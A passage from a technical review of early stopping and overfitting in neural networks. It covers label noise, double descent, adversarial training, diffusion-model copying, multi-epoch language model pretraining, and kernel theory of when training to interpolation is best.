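Validation can work without clean labels if the mistakes are random. With ten classes and 40% wrong labels spread evenly, a network with true accuracy $a$ agrees with about $0.6a + 0.4(1-a)/9$ of the noisy labels. If true accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, measured accuracy rises from 48.9% to 50%, so the ranking of checkpoints stays the same but the differences between them are nearly halved.

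### An exception to the order

*Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, concludes that there is enough evidence that networks mainly learn patterns early in training. But Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found that accuracy on wrong labels rose slightly sooner than accuracy on correct ones at the very start of training. They trained networks with one hidden layer to add two numbers modulo 113, using the whole training set for every step, and found the same order in small and large networks and with several training algorithms.

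The clustering argument does not apply to this task, because two sums that share one number always have different answers. But Liu and Lu saw a similar early order when they trained a three-layer network on MNIST, where images of the same digit do resemble each other. They suggest that wrong labels can produce larger gradients per example when each step uses the whole training set. Li and colleagues' theorem also assumes such steps, so batch size alone cannot explain the disagreement. The difference in speed was modest, but it shows that the usual order depends on the data and the training method.

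### Whether later training must do harm

The clustering argument shows that the network reaches a good stopping point early in training. It does not establish whether the network gets worse after that, which depends on how memorising the wrong labels changes its predictions for new inputs.

In the cluster of ten examples, suppose a new input has a kernel value of 0.99 with all ten. Its output is 0.60 at time 5 and still 0.60 at time 5,000, although the network has memorised both wrong labels by then. Now suppose another new input is much closer to one of the mislabelled examples, with a kernel value of 0.999. Its output ends at about −0.84, so memorising the wrong labels puts it in the wrong class. The training outputs follow the same two phases in both cases, so the results differ only because of the new input's position.

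Memorising wrong labels harms some real networks but not others. It lowered the accuracy of Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST network by 31 percentage points when 40% of the labels were wrong, while Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's large image networks did best after fitting every random label. Theoretical studies of shallow networks that learn features, including one by Han and colleagues in 2025, have found that fitting the noise eventually does harm.

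A network can also keep the true rule while its outputs follow the wrong labels. Liu and Lu trained networks on sums, 80% of which had wrong labels, then kept only the strongest frequency in each hidden unit's weights. The filtered networks were almost perfectly accurate on new sums. Without filtering, larger networks generalised better than smaller ones even after both had fitted all the wrong labels. These networks had a penalty on their weights, which may have helped.

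The second theorem of Li and colleagues shows that the weights must move a long way to fit a wrong label. This does not close this gap, because a long move can leave most predictions unchanged, or even improve the features they depend on.

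## How the test error of deep networks moves during long training

Theory can show that a network passes a good stopping point, but only a long training run can show how much worse the network gets after that point. Since 2016, researchers have published such runs for image classifiers, classifiers that have to withstand attacks, image generators and language models. Many of these studies measured the decline in hindsight, by comparing later results with those from the epoch with the lowest test error.

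### Random labels and ImageNet

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) that ordinary image classifiers can memorise random labels. On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network with 1.6 million weights reached 100% training accuracy on random labels, but its test accuracy was 9.8%, no better than guessing. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the much larger Inception V3 network fitted 95% of the random labels. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones.

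They also recorded the best test accuracy during training on the original ImageNet labels:

| Other remedies in use | Training accuracy at the end | Test accuracy at the end | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 59.8% | 63.2% |
| Weight decay | 90.6% | 67.2% | 72.6% |
| Random changes to the images | 92.3% | 73.0% | not given |

Stopping at the best epoch would have lowered the test error by 3.4 percentage points without other regularisation and by 5.4 with weight decay. In a linear model, stopping early brings no further improvement once the penalty is set to its best value, so either this weight decay was too weak or it acts differently in a deep network. Random changes to the images, such as cropping and altering the colours, lowered the error by 13 points, far more than stopping could have.

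On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues saw no potential gain from stopping at all, although those networks fitted their training labels just as closely.

### A second fall in test error

The test error of a deep network can also rise and then fall again, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-18 networks of many widths for up to 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, with 20% of the labels wrong. The narrowest networks never came close to fitting the training set, and their test error fell throughout. Networks of medium width only just fitted it by the end, and their test error followed the usual U-shaped curve. In the wide networks, test error fell, rose until the training error was close to zero, and then fell again.

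Nakkiran and colleagues explain all three patterns with effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a given network, trained in a given way for a given time, can fit almost perfectly. This number grows with training time and network size. They propose that test error can rise when this complexity is close to the number of training examples. A network that can only just fit the data has essentially one way to do so, and wrong labels distort that fit. With more capacity, the network can fit the data in many ways, and gradient descent finds one that the wrong labels distort less.

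The second fall appeared with three training algorithms and three kinds of learning-rate schedule. It depended on label noise, since it did not appear in any of the settings they checked without added noise. With 10% wrong labels, the test error at the end of training was sometimes lower than at the first minimum. They therefore warn against always stopping when test error starts to rise.

They also concluded that early stopping helps only in a relatively narrow range of model sizes. Their results for translation networks suggest that the range is not always narrow. These networks, trained on 160,000 to 200,000 sentence pairs without added noise, had a much lower test loss at the best stopping time than at the end of training. After long training, some translation networks also did worse when trained on 18,000 sentences than on 4,000, and early stopping removed this effect.

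Whether test error falls a second time can depend on the length of the run. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), a study of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, test error fell again within 4,000 epochs only in networks wide enough to fit the training set.

### Two parts that learn at different speeds

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, rejected the idea that the second fall in test error comes from growing complexity, because they found that the variance of a five-layer convolutional network's predictions rose throughout training. If growing complexity caused the fall, the variance should rise and then fall, as it does when networks get larger.

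Their explanation is that different parts of a model learn at different speeds, and each part has its own U-shaped error curve. If the curves reach their minima at very different times, their sum has two minima. The linear theory already contains this effect, as the earlier example with one fast and one slow direction showed. With finite steps, and a separate step size $\eta_i$ for each direction, the excess risk from direction $i$ after $t$ steps is

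$$L_i b_i^2\,(1-\eta_i L_i)^{2t} + \frac{s^2}{n}\left(1-(1-\eta_i L_i)^t\right)^2.$$

Heckel and Yilmaz use two features as an illustration. The fast one has eigenvalue 1 and true weight 1.5, and the slow one has eigenvalue 0.0225 and true weight 10, so both contribute the same signal, $L_i b_i^2 = 2.25$. The noise term $s^2/n$ is 2. Both step sizes are 0.05, except in the last column, where the slow feature has a step size of 2.22 and so learns as quickly as the fast one.

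| Step | Fast feature | Slow feature | Total excess risk | Total with adjusted step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 2.17 | 3.23 | 2.13 |
| 76 | 1.92 | 1.91 | 3.83 | 3.84 |
| 670 | 2.00 | 1.06 | 3.06 | 4.00 |
| no limit | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

With equal step sizes, the error has a first minimum at step 16 and a lower one at step 670. The error does not fall below the first minimum until about step 350, so a patience rule that checks every step stops too early if its patience is below about 335 steps. It then returns the model from step 16, which has 6% more excess risk than the best one. This difference would be larger if the slow feature contained more of the signal.

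With the adjusted step size, both features reach their minima at about step 15. The second fall disappears, and the lowest excess risk is 2.12, 31% below the best value with equal step sizes. The final error is still 4.00, because step sizes don't change where training ends. Removing double descent makes early stopping more valuable, and a short patience is enough.

To test the idea on deep networks, Heckel and Yilmaz trained the five-layer network and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. In the five-layer network, the largest singular values of the Jacobian at the start of training belonged mostly to the last layer, so that layer learned fastest. Lowering its learning rate removed the second fall in test error and gave a lower minimum. Lowering the learning rate of the later half of ResNet-18's layers also removed the second fall. This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that wrong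 labels harm later layers first.

These experiments support the explanation but don't prove it, since changing one layer's learning rate also changes what the other layers learn. Heckel and Yilmaz's theorem for networks covers only two layers and requires a width of order $n^{10}$, so it describes lazy training.

### Training against attacks

The clearest case for early stopping in deep networks comes from adversarial training, which protects a classifier against attackers who alter its inputs. Each training step searches for a harmful change to each training image, then trains the network on the altered images. The robust error is the share of test images that the network gets wrong under attack.

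Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that the robust test error rises late in training on every dataset they tried. The table covers attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel and attacks with a limit on the total change to the image. The final values are averages over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Best robust error, limit per pixel | Final | Best robust error, limit on total change | Final |
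|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.0% | 45.6% | 25.2% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 56.8% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 63.0% | 94.8% |

On CIFAR-10, test error was lowest shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100. With smoother learning-rate schedules, test error changed more gradually, but it still rose after reaching its minimum, and that minimum was higher. For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training networks that others had released.

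Early stopping reduced robust error as much as years of work on better algorithms had. TRADES, then one of the leading methods, had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. With the same architecture and attack, plain adversarial training reached 42.3% at its best checkpoint. TRADES also depended on early stopping, since its error rose to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end. They chose these checkpoints by test error, but using a validation set worked almost as well. With 1,000 images held out for validation, a ResNet-18 reached a robust error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the checkpoint with the lowest test error.

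Other remedies did not replace stopping. With the best setting of a penalty on the squared weights, the same ResNet-18 reached a robust error of 46.4% during training but ended at 55.2%, so the near-equivalence of stopping and a penalty in linear models does not hold here. With either of two methods of altering the training images, the network ended at about 49%. Only extra unlabelled images combined with stopping gave a large improvement, to 40.2%. Wider networks had a lower robust error at their best point, but their error still rose afterwards.

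Later work has shown what the late rise depends on:

- **Strength of the attack.** On CIFAR-10, the rise is severe when the attacker can change each pixel by 8/255 of its range and much milder at 2/255, according to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025).
- **Amount of data.** In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), the best checkpoint came at epoch 86 or 88 of 400 with the ordinary CIFAR-10 images. With 20 million generated images added, it came at the end of training, and short runs were worse.
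- **Training objective.** *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method that chooses the attacks by a different criterion from the training loss. Its last checkpoint is about as good as its best, but that best is only comparable to what older methods reach with stopping.
- **Training algorithm.** Muon, a newer optimiser, speeds up the early phase but does not remove the late rise. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) still recommends stopping by robust validation accuracy.

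Hou and colleagues' theory for very wide networks also predicts that long training does more harm under attack. But in their theory the harm comes from noisy labels, and nobody had added label noise to these datasets.

### Image generators that start to copy

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. To train one, people add noise to real images and teach the network to predict that noise. A network that minimised this training loss exactly would generate only copies of its training images. This copying is the extreme form of overfitting, and it can occur without any wrong labels.

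Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained such networks on 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated image as copied if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. A network with 4 million weights produced good images after about 100,000 steps, however many training images it had. Copying began after about 300 steps per training image, or about 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and 3 million for 10,000. The test loss began to rise somewhat before copying began.

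With more training images, the period in which stopping works is longer, so a stopping rule can be less precise. By these figures, the period vanishes when the number of images falls to roughly 330. With 32,768 images, the test loss was still close to the training loss after 11 million steps.

More images delay copying even when the network sees each of them just as often. Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, so after a given number of steps every network had seen each of its images equally often. The time at which copying began still grew in proportion to the number of images.

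Doubling the network's width halved both the time it took to learn to generate images and the time it took to start copying training images. Bonnaire and colleagues also analysed a linear model with random fixed features, in which the eigenvalues determine these two times. The model first learns a smooth rule that barely depends on which images are in the training set, and fits the details of individual images much later. This linear account of overfitting correctly predicts the main pattern in a real image generator.

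### Language models that reread their data

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most early large models trained on each piece of text only once, so they could not overfit through repeated training on the same text. People now repeat data more often because computing power is growing faster than the supply of text.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure how repeating training data affects the loss. A model with 8.7 billion weights, trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, ended with a validation loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one epoch on 178 billion tokens. Training for longer continued to lower the loss up to about 16 epochs. In some runs of 44 epochs, the loss rose midway through training. Their formula for predicting the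 loss underestimated it in those runs because it assumes that extra epochs can stop helping but can't raise the loss.

Measurements from 2026 show the harm directly. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of different sizes on the same limited text, without weight decay:

| Weights | Text | Longest training | Lowest loss at | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
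| 59 million | 1 billion tokens from the web | 64 epochs | not reached | no clear rise |
| 127 million | 1 billion tokens from the web | 32 epochs | 15.3 epochs | rises, but stays below the loss after one epoch |
| 2 billion | 1 billion tokens from the web | 32 epochs | 3.6 epochs | rises above the loss after one epoch |
| 59 million | 0.2 billion tokens of code | 16 epochs | 4 to 8 epochs | rises by 0.16 bits per byte |
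| 59 million | 0.2 billion tokens of books | 16 epochs | not reached | no rise |

Larger models reached their minimum test error sooner, and their error rose more afterwards. When the amount of text grew in proportion to model size, the best number of epochs on web text stayed at about four for every size from 23 million to 1.2 billion weights.

Other experiments gave similar results. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the validation loss of a model trained for 100 epochs was lowest at epoch 16, then rose for the rest of the run to well above its value after one epoch. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) reports minima after 9 to 14 epochs for a model of fixed size, across several amounts of text. The best number of steps therefore grows roughly in proportion to the data, as does the number of steps before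 image generators start copying their training images. In the linear example with the kernel $\min(x,x')$, the best number of steps grew more slowly than the data.

Like early stopping, stronger weight decay can limit the harm. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on 200 million tokens. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many epochs raised the loss, and even with the best number of epochs, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. With weight decay about 30 times stronger, the loss fell steadily as the models grew. The best runs still lasted only 8 or 16 epochs, so the number of epochs still mattered.

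*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* reports that averaging the predictions of several separately trained models also reduces the late rise in test error, which suggests that part of the rise comes from random differences between runs. Kim and colleagues found that when many models are averaged, each should train for more epochs, with less weight decay, than a model used alone. The best stopping time therefore depends on whether the model will be used alone or averaged with others.

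For language models, "stopping early" usually means planning a shorter run. Chai and Xiong trained a separate model for each number of epochs and lowered the learning rate towards the end of each run. They found that using checkpoints from the middle of a longer run to compare numbers of epochs can give the wrong ranking, because the learning rate has not yet come down. An ordinary patience rule compares such checkpoints, so it may stop training at a poor point.

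### When the loss rises and the answers improve

A language model can get better at its tasks while its validation loss rises, just as a classifier can make fewer mistakes while its loss rises. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), ordinary language models trained past their lowest validation loss often continued to improve on multiple-choice tests, where the model's answer is the option with the lowest loss. For example, further training might raise the loss of the right answer from 2.0 to 2.5 and that of the best wrong answer from 2.2 to 3.5. The model then predicts the text less well but chooses the right answer by a wider margin. In the experiments, this margin widened throughout training. Performance on code-writing tests eventually fell, but usually later than the loss began to rise.

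Validation loss can also worsen while accuracy improves during fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when a model with 7 billion weights trained repeatedly on worked solutions to reasoning problems, its validation loss rose substantially, but its accuracy on other problems improved with every increase in the number of epochs. Early stopping based on validation loss would have ended training far too soon.

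*Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) reports the opposite result for training on a limited amount of mathematical text for up to 180 epochs. Accuracy on mathematics problems began to fall when the validation loss began to rise. The two experiments differ in their data, models and length of training, so they do not show which difference explains the conflicting results. Anyone who cares about accuracy on a task has to measure it during training, since a rising validation loss does not always mean that accuracy is falling.

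### Which conditions go with late harm

Wrong labels make image classifiers more likely to get worse late in training, as linear theory predicts, but they are not necessary for it, since the ImageNet, adversarial and diffusion runs all got worse without added label noise. Text always contains label noise in the sense used here, because nobody can predict the next word with certainty. Yet Chai and Xiong found that repetition did more harm with more predictable kinds of text, such as code, than with books, which is the reverse of what we would expect if more noise simply meant more harm. One possible reason is that predictable text contains less new information per token, so a model runs out of useful things to learn from it sooner.

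Fresh data prevents or delays the harm from long training in every setting where researchers have varied the amount of data for a fixed model. But a number of epochs that is safe for one model may harm another. Four epochs do almost no harm to a language model if it has plenty of text for its size, while image classifiers often train for hundreds of epochs without harm.

Wide classifiers recovered from the harm of wrong labels when narrower ones did not, but larger language models overfitted sooner and more severely than smaller ones. In Advani and colleagues' linear theory, having far more weights than examples limits overtraining. Kim and colleagues' largest model had seven weights for every token of text, yet without strong weight decay it did worse than a smaller one. Tokens from the same text are not independent examples, so the comparison with the linear theory is rough, but it provides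 no evidence that extra size protects language models as it protects linear ones.

Overconfidence can explain part of a late rise in cross-entropy, but not the adversarial results, where the error rate also rises, or the results on image generators, which are trained with squared loss. In both cases, the network's predictions get worse.

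## Image networks that gain nothing from stopping

In October 2026, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová proposed that large, deep image classifiers with competitive accuracy do not benefit from early stopping, even when many labels are random. They also solved a kernel model in which training to the end is best. But other experiments have found deep image networks that gain a lot from early stopping.

### Cats, dogs and randomly labelled cars

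In the main experiment, the networks had to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 photographs. The training set contained 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with their true labels, and 1,400 automobiles, each labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. Nothing in a picture of a car predicts such a label, so a network can only memorise it. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová measured the test error on 2,000 new cats and dogs, and the memorisation error, the share of training automobiles whose random labels a network gets wrong. The memorisation error starts near 50% and reaches zero once the network has memorised every random label.

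The experiments compared a convolutional network with fixed random features, which is a linear model, with convolutional networks of two, four and six layers and residual networks of nominal depth 16 and 28. Each came in three sizes, with about 1, 10 and 100 trained weights per training image. Training ran for 1,500 epochs on squared loss at a constant learning rate, and results were averaged over about 30 runs from different initial weights. Training used no weight decay or random changes to the images, either of which might have hidden a late rise in test error.

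In the fixed-feature models and the smaller or shallower networks, test error fell and then rose as the memorisation error approached zero. In the larger deep networks, test error reached its minimum only after the memorisation error had reached zero, and changed little after that.

### What the controls add

A network might memorise the cars without harming its predictions for cats and dogs because cars look different. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore replaced the cars with 1,400 more images of cats and dogs, labelled at random. At the two larger sizes, the deep networks again had their lowest test error after memorising all the random labels. Their test error then rose less than that of the two-layer and fixed-feature models, but the rise was still visible for some architectures. The original result may therefore depend partly on the randomly labelled images being of a different kind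 from the others.

With two classes, a random label is right half the time, so only 10% of the labels in this version were wrong. In most of the experiments with wrong labels described earlier, at least 20% of the labels were wrong.

Other controls changed the training:

- **Training algorithm.** They halved the learning rate, enlarged the batches, removed momentum or switched to Adam, a widely used algorithm that adapts the step size for each weight. In every case, the final test error was closer to its minimum in the large deep networks than in the others.
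- **Data.** They trained a residual network on 1,536 to 9,216 images, with up to 80% random labels. It memorised all of them, and its test error stayed close to its minimum in runs of up to 400 epochs. The level of that error varied a lot.
- **Loss and augmentation.** They trained five architectures with cross-entropy on randomly cropped and mirrored images, for 1,000 to 2,000 epochs. Test error levelled off while the training loss kept falling.

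The flat curves in the cross-entropy runs are weaker evidence than their length suggests. The learning rate had dropped to 1% of its peak by epoch 400, so the steps in the next 1,600 epochs add up to only 16 epochs at the peak rate. The runs with squared loss and a constant learning rate do not have this problem.

Training loss was still above zero at the end of every run, so the networks had not interpolated the data, although they classified every training image as labelled. Test error could still rise with longer training. The experiments cover only two classes and a few thousand images. Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet networks got worse late in training without any added noise, but those runs left out the random image changes needed for good accuracy, so they may not count against a hypothesis about competitive networks.

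### A kernel with room for noise

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová investigated whether training to the end can ever be best with noisy labels by analysing a kernel model trained on squared loss. Its inputs are random points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and the number of training examples grows in proportion to $d$. A linear rule divides the inputs into two classes, labelled 1 and −1, but a share $e$ of the training labels are random. The kernel is a smooth function of $r = x\cdot x'/d$, where $x$ and $x'$ are two inputs.

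In many dimensions, two different random inputs are nearly perpendicular, so $r$ is close to 0. An input paired with itself has $r = 1$. Close to 0, a smooth kernel is nearly a straight line in $r$, so the matrix of kernel values between training inputs is approximately

$$K \approx \mu_1^2\, C + \mu_\star^2\, I,$$

apart from a constant that does not affect the errors. The matrix $C$ contains the values of $r$, and $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The number $\mu_1^2$ is the kernel's slope at $r = 0$, and $\mu_\star^2$ is the height of the kernel at $r = 1$ above the straight line.

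The first part of this sum links different inputs, and the model learns the rule through it. The diagonal part links each training input only to itself, so fitting a random label through it changes the output at that input and almost nowhere else. The narrow spikes in the kernel that Hou and colleagues examined have a similar effect.

Whether early stopping helps depends only on $\mu_1/\mu_\star$ and the share of random labels. The threshold is

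$$c(e) = \left[\frac{\pi}{2(1-e)^2} - 1\right]^{-1/2}.$$

Test error falls until the model interpolates if $\mu_1/\mu_\star$ is at most $c(e)$, and eventually rises if the ratio is larger. The amount of data and the size of the initial weights affect the test error curve but not the threshold $c(e)$.

The formula comes from how well a linear function can fit the labels. Such a function can explain a share $2(1-e)^2/\pi$ of their variance, and the rest acts as noise. The square of $c(e)$ is the ratio of explained to unexplained variance. The last column of the table applies the threshold to the Gaussian kernel $e^{-\eta(1-r)}$, which becomes narrower as $\eta$ grows.

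| Random labels | Variance a linear function explains | $c(e)$ | Training to the end is best if $\eta$ is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64% | 1.32 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 52% | 1.03 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 41% | 0.83 | 1.6 |

The more random labels there are, the stronger the diagonal part must be to absorb them. Some kernels need early stopping even without random labels, because a linear function cannot equal 1 on one side of a boundary and −1 on the other. Advani and colleagues had similarly found that the part of the target a model cannot represent acts like label noise.

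There are three regimes:

- **Above the threshold**, the model fits too much noise through the part that also determines its predictions for new inputs. Test error falls and then rises, so training should stop early.
- **Below the threshold**, training to the end is best for the given kernel, but a kernel with a stronger linear part would do better.
- **Exactly at the threshold**, the fully trained model has the lowest test error of any kernel of this type at any time.

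In the last case, a model that fits every random label exactly does better than any early-stopped model with a kernel of this type.

### Why a penalty beats stopping here

For new inputs, the diagonal part of the kernel acts like a ridge penalty. After full training, the model fits every training label, but its spectral filter for new inputs is $L/(L+q)$, the same as for ridge regression, where $L$ is an eigenvalue of $C$ and $q = \mu_\star^2/\mu_1^2$.

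The best value of $q$ is $1/c(e)^2$, the ratio of noise to signal in the labels. A kernel at or below the threshold already has a built-in penalty of at least this strength. Stark and Steinberger, and separately Sonthalia and colleagues, had found that early stopping only hurts under such a penalty, and the same reasoning explains the threshold.

Above the threshold, $q$ is too small, and an explicit penalty can make up the difference exactly. Stopping can't correct every direction exactly, because its filter has a different shape from the penalty's. The table shows this when 10% of labels are random, where the best $q$ is 0.94. Only the relative sizes of the learned weights affect the predicted class, so each row is scaled to 1 in the fastest direction. Time is in units of $1/\mu_1^2$.

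| Model | $L = 2$ | $L = 0.5$ | $L = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 1 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| $q = 0.1$, trained to the end | 1 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| $q = 0.1$, with an added penalty of 0.84 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| $q = 0.1$, stopped at time 1.3 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| $q = 3$, trained to the end | 1 | 0.36 | 0.08 |

With $q = 0.1$, full training gives the slow, noisy directions too much weight. Stopping at time 1.3 corrects nearly all of this, so the penalty has only a small advantage. With $q = 3$, the slow directions have too little weight even after full training. Stopping early makes this worse, and correcting it would take a negative penalty.

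Early stopping may help very little even above the threshold. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová calculated that, for a kernel with $\mu_1/\mu_\star = 0.73$, stopping starts to help when more than 26% of the labels are random. Their map of the gains beyond that point has contours at only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points of test error. In their simulations with some other kernels and initial weights, late training does much more harm.

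The theory assumes that the rule is unrelated to the directions in which the inputs vary most. If the rule lies along those directions, the threshold can change. As shown earlier, stopping can also do better than any single penalty in that case.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová do not claim that deep networks learn a kernel at the threshold. They also trained Gaussian kernels of several widths on 3,072 CIFAR-10 images, again with randomly labelled automobiles. Test error rose clearly late in training for some widths and barely for others, but the kernels with little late rise did not always have the lowest error. A flat test curve therefore does not show that a network's features are the best for its task.

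### Early stopping that nobody chose

In 2023, Lai and colleagues gave another explanation for why networks that fit all their labels often generalise well. A network can reach 100% training accuracy long before its loss is close to zero, so people who end training at that point have stopped early without choosing to, which Lai and colleagues call implicit early stopping. This would explain why others had reported good results even though Lai and colleagues proved that wide networks generalise poorly after fitting noisy labels exactly.

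In the first experiment, a network with 1,000 hidden units was trained on four points on a line, labelled 0, 1, 0 and 1. With either squared loss or cross-entropy, it classified all four points correctly long before the loss was near zero.

They then proposed that the strength of the signal determines how good this accidental stopping point is. A network should reach 100% training accuracy close to its best stopping time if the labels are clean, but only when it has almost interpolated if many labels are wrong. To test this, they scattered 100 points in a cube and labelled each from 0 to 7 according to which eighth of the cube it was in. They replaced each label with a random one with probability 0%, 30% or 60%, and trained a network with 10,000 hidden units. They did the same with AlexNet, an early deep convolutional network, on CIFAR-10.

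In both experiments, the gap between the best stopping time and the time when training accuracy reached 100% grew with the share of random labels. On the clean artificial data, the gap was tiny and waiting for 100% accuracy did almost no harm. The AlexNet runs could not show much about training to zero loss, because the learning rate shrank by 5% every epoch. However long a run lasts at that rate of decay, its steps add up to at most 20 epochs at the initial learning rate.

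The experiments from 2026 contradict part of this explanation. The large deep networks had their lowest test error after memorising every random label, and further training hardly raised it. If 100% training accuracy were only an accidental stopping point, networks with many random labels should have reached their lowest test error earlier and got worse with more training. In the solvable kernel model too, test error can reach its minimum before or after training accuracy reaches 100%, depending on the initial weights, the amount of data and the kernel.

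Implicit early stopping could still explain the results if much longer training would have harmed the deep networks. In the one-dimensional theory of Lai and colleagues, fitting all the noise in 1,000 examples takes about 70,000 times as long as reaching the best stopping time, ignoring constants. The deep networks in the 2026 experiments may have been far from fitting all the noise. The comparison with the fixed-feature models is also uneven, because Boncoraglio and Zdeborová used a formula to follow those models for up to $10^{12}$ steps, against 82,500 for the others. But the two-layer networks got worse within the same 1,500 epochs, so too little training cannot be the only reason that the deep networks did not.

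The famous experiments also probably did not all stop as soon as training accuracy reached 100%. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, note that the networks of Zhang and colleagues reached essentially zero cross-entropy loss and still predicted reasonably well, even with noisy labels.

### Benign and tempered overfitting

Overfitting is benign if a model fits noisy labels exactly and its excess risk still approaches zero as the data grow. Bartlett and colleagues worked out when this happens in linear regression with more features than examples. Gradient descent from zero then ends at the smallest weights that fit every label. The noise adds an excess risk of the order of

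$$s^2\left(\frac{k}{n} + \frac{n}{R}\right), \qquad R = \frac{\left(\sum_{i>k} L_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k} L_i^2},$$

where $s^2$ is the noise variance, $n$ the number of examples and $k$ the number of strong directions. The number $R$ measures how many weak directions there effectively are. If $R$ is large, the model can spread the noise over so many weak directions that it barely affects any new prediction. With 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions and 100,000 equally weak ones, the noise adds about 2% of its variance, ignoring constants. The eigenvalues of the weak directions must also have a small sum compared with $n$, or the model won't learn the signal properly.

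These conditions are restrictive. If there are infinitely many directions with fixed eigenvalues, the eigenvalues must shrink only just fast enough for their sum to be finite. Benign overfitting is more common when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. Bartlett and colleagues say their theorem does not directly apply even to very wide networks, whose features are not independent in the way it requires. The distribution of the inputs can matter too, according to *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026), which studies solutions that are smallest by measures other than the squared size of the weights.

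Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, argue that overfitting in real networks usually falls between benign and catastrophic. They call overfitting tempered if the excess risk settles at a positive, finite value as the data grow, and catastrophic if the excess risk grows without limit or, in classification, if the model does no better than guessing. For a kernel whose $k$-th eigenvalue shrinks like $k^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha > 1$, they calculated that the excess risk after full training approaches $(\alpha - 1)s^2$.

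For very wide, fully connected networks with $\max(0,\cdot)$ units and inputs on a sphere, $\alpha$ is $(d+1)/d$, so the excess risk is about $s^2/d$. In ten dimensions, interpolation would leave an excess risk of about 10% of the noise variance however much data there is, while Mallinar and colleagues expect the excess risk of a well-stopped network to approach zero. The calculation is approximate because it treats the kernel's features as independent random numbers. In one dimension it gives an excess risk of $s^2$, compared with the $\tfrac23 s^2$ that follows from the proof by Lai and colleagues for evenly spaced inputs.

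Early stopping can improve generalisation even when overfitting is benign. Suppose that with $n$ training examples, the excess risk is $1/n$ at the best stopping time and $10/n$ at the end of training. Both approach zero as $n$ grows, so the overfitting is benign, but stopping at the best time removes 90% of the excess risk at every sample size.

Interpolation can also be optimal without being benign, meaning that it gives the lowest error of any stopping time but the error is still well above that of a perfect classifier. In the kernel model of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, with 1.5 examples per dimension and 10% random labels, their formula implies that the best kernel misclassifies about 25% of new inputs after full training. No kernel of that type does better at any stopping time, although a perfect classifier would make no mistakes.

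### Deep networks that do gain from stopping

Mallinar and colleagues also trained real networks, and one of their results conflicts with the 2026 hypothesis. They trained wide residual networks of nominal depth 28 to tell zeros from ones in photographs of house numbers, with up to half of the training labels flipped. They chose the stopping epoch by cross-validation on two halves of the data. With early stopping, the test error approached zero as the training set grew, even with considerable label noise. With training to interpolation, the test error quickly levelled off as the training set grew, at a value that rose roughly in proportion to the share of flipped labels.

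In a simpler experiment, Mallinar and colleagues trained a fully connected network with four hidden layers to predict a constant from noisy labels. The test loss came close to its lowest possible value early in training. It started to rise when the training loss fell below the noise variance, which can happen only if the network fits noise.

The two studies used similar residual networks but different label noise. Flipping 20% of the labels makes 20% of them wrong, while randomising 20% makes only 10% wrong. The flipped labels also belonged to the digits the network had to classify, whereas every cat and dog in the main 2026 experiment had its true label.

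The length of training also differed, at 60 epochs for the house-number networks and 1,500 in the main 2026 experiment. Longer training might have reduced the harm, because Nakkiran and colleagues found that test error can fall a second time in wide networks with wrong labels. Neither study separates the effects of the kind of noise and the length of training, but some deep networks got visibly worse when the random labels were on cats and dogs. This suggests that at least part of the disagreement comes from which images have the wrong labels.

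## Networks whose features change during training

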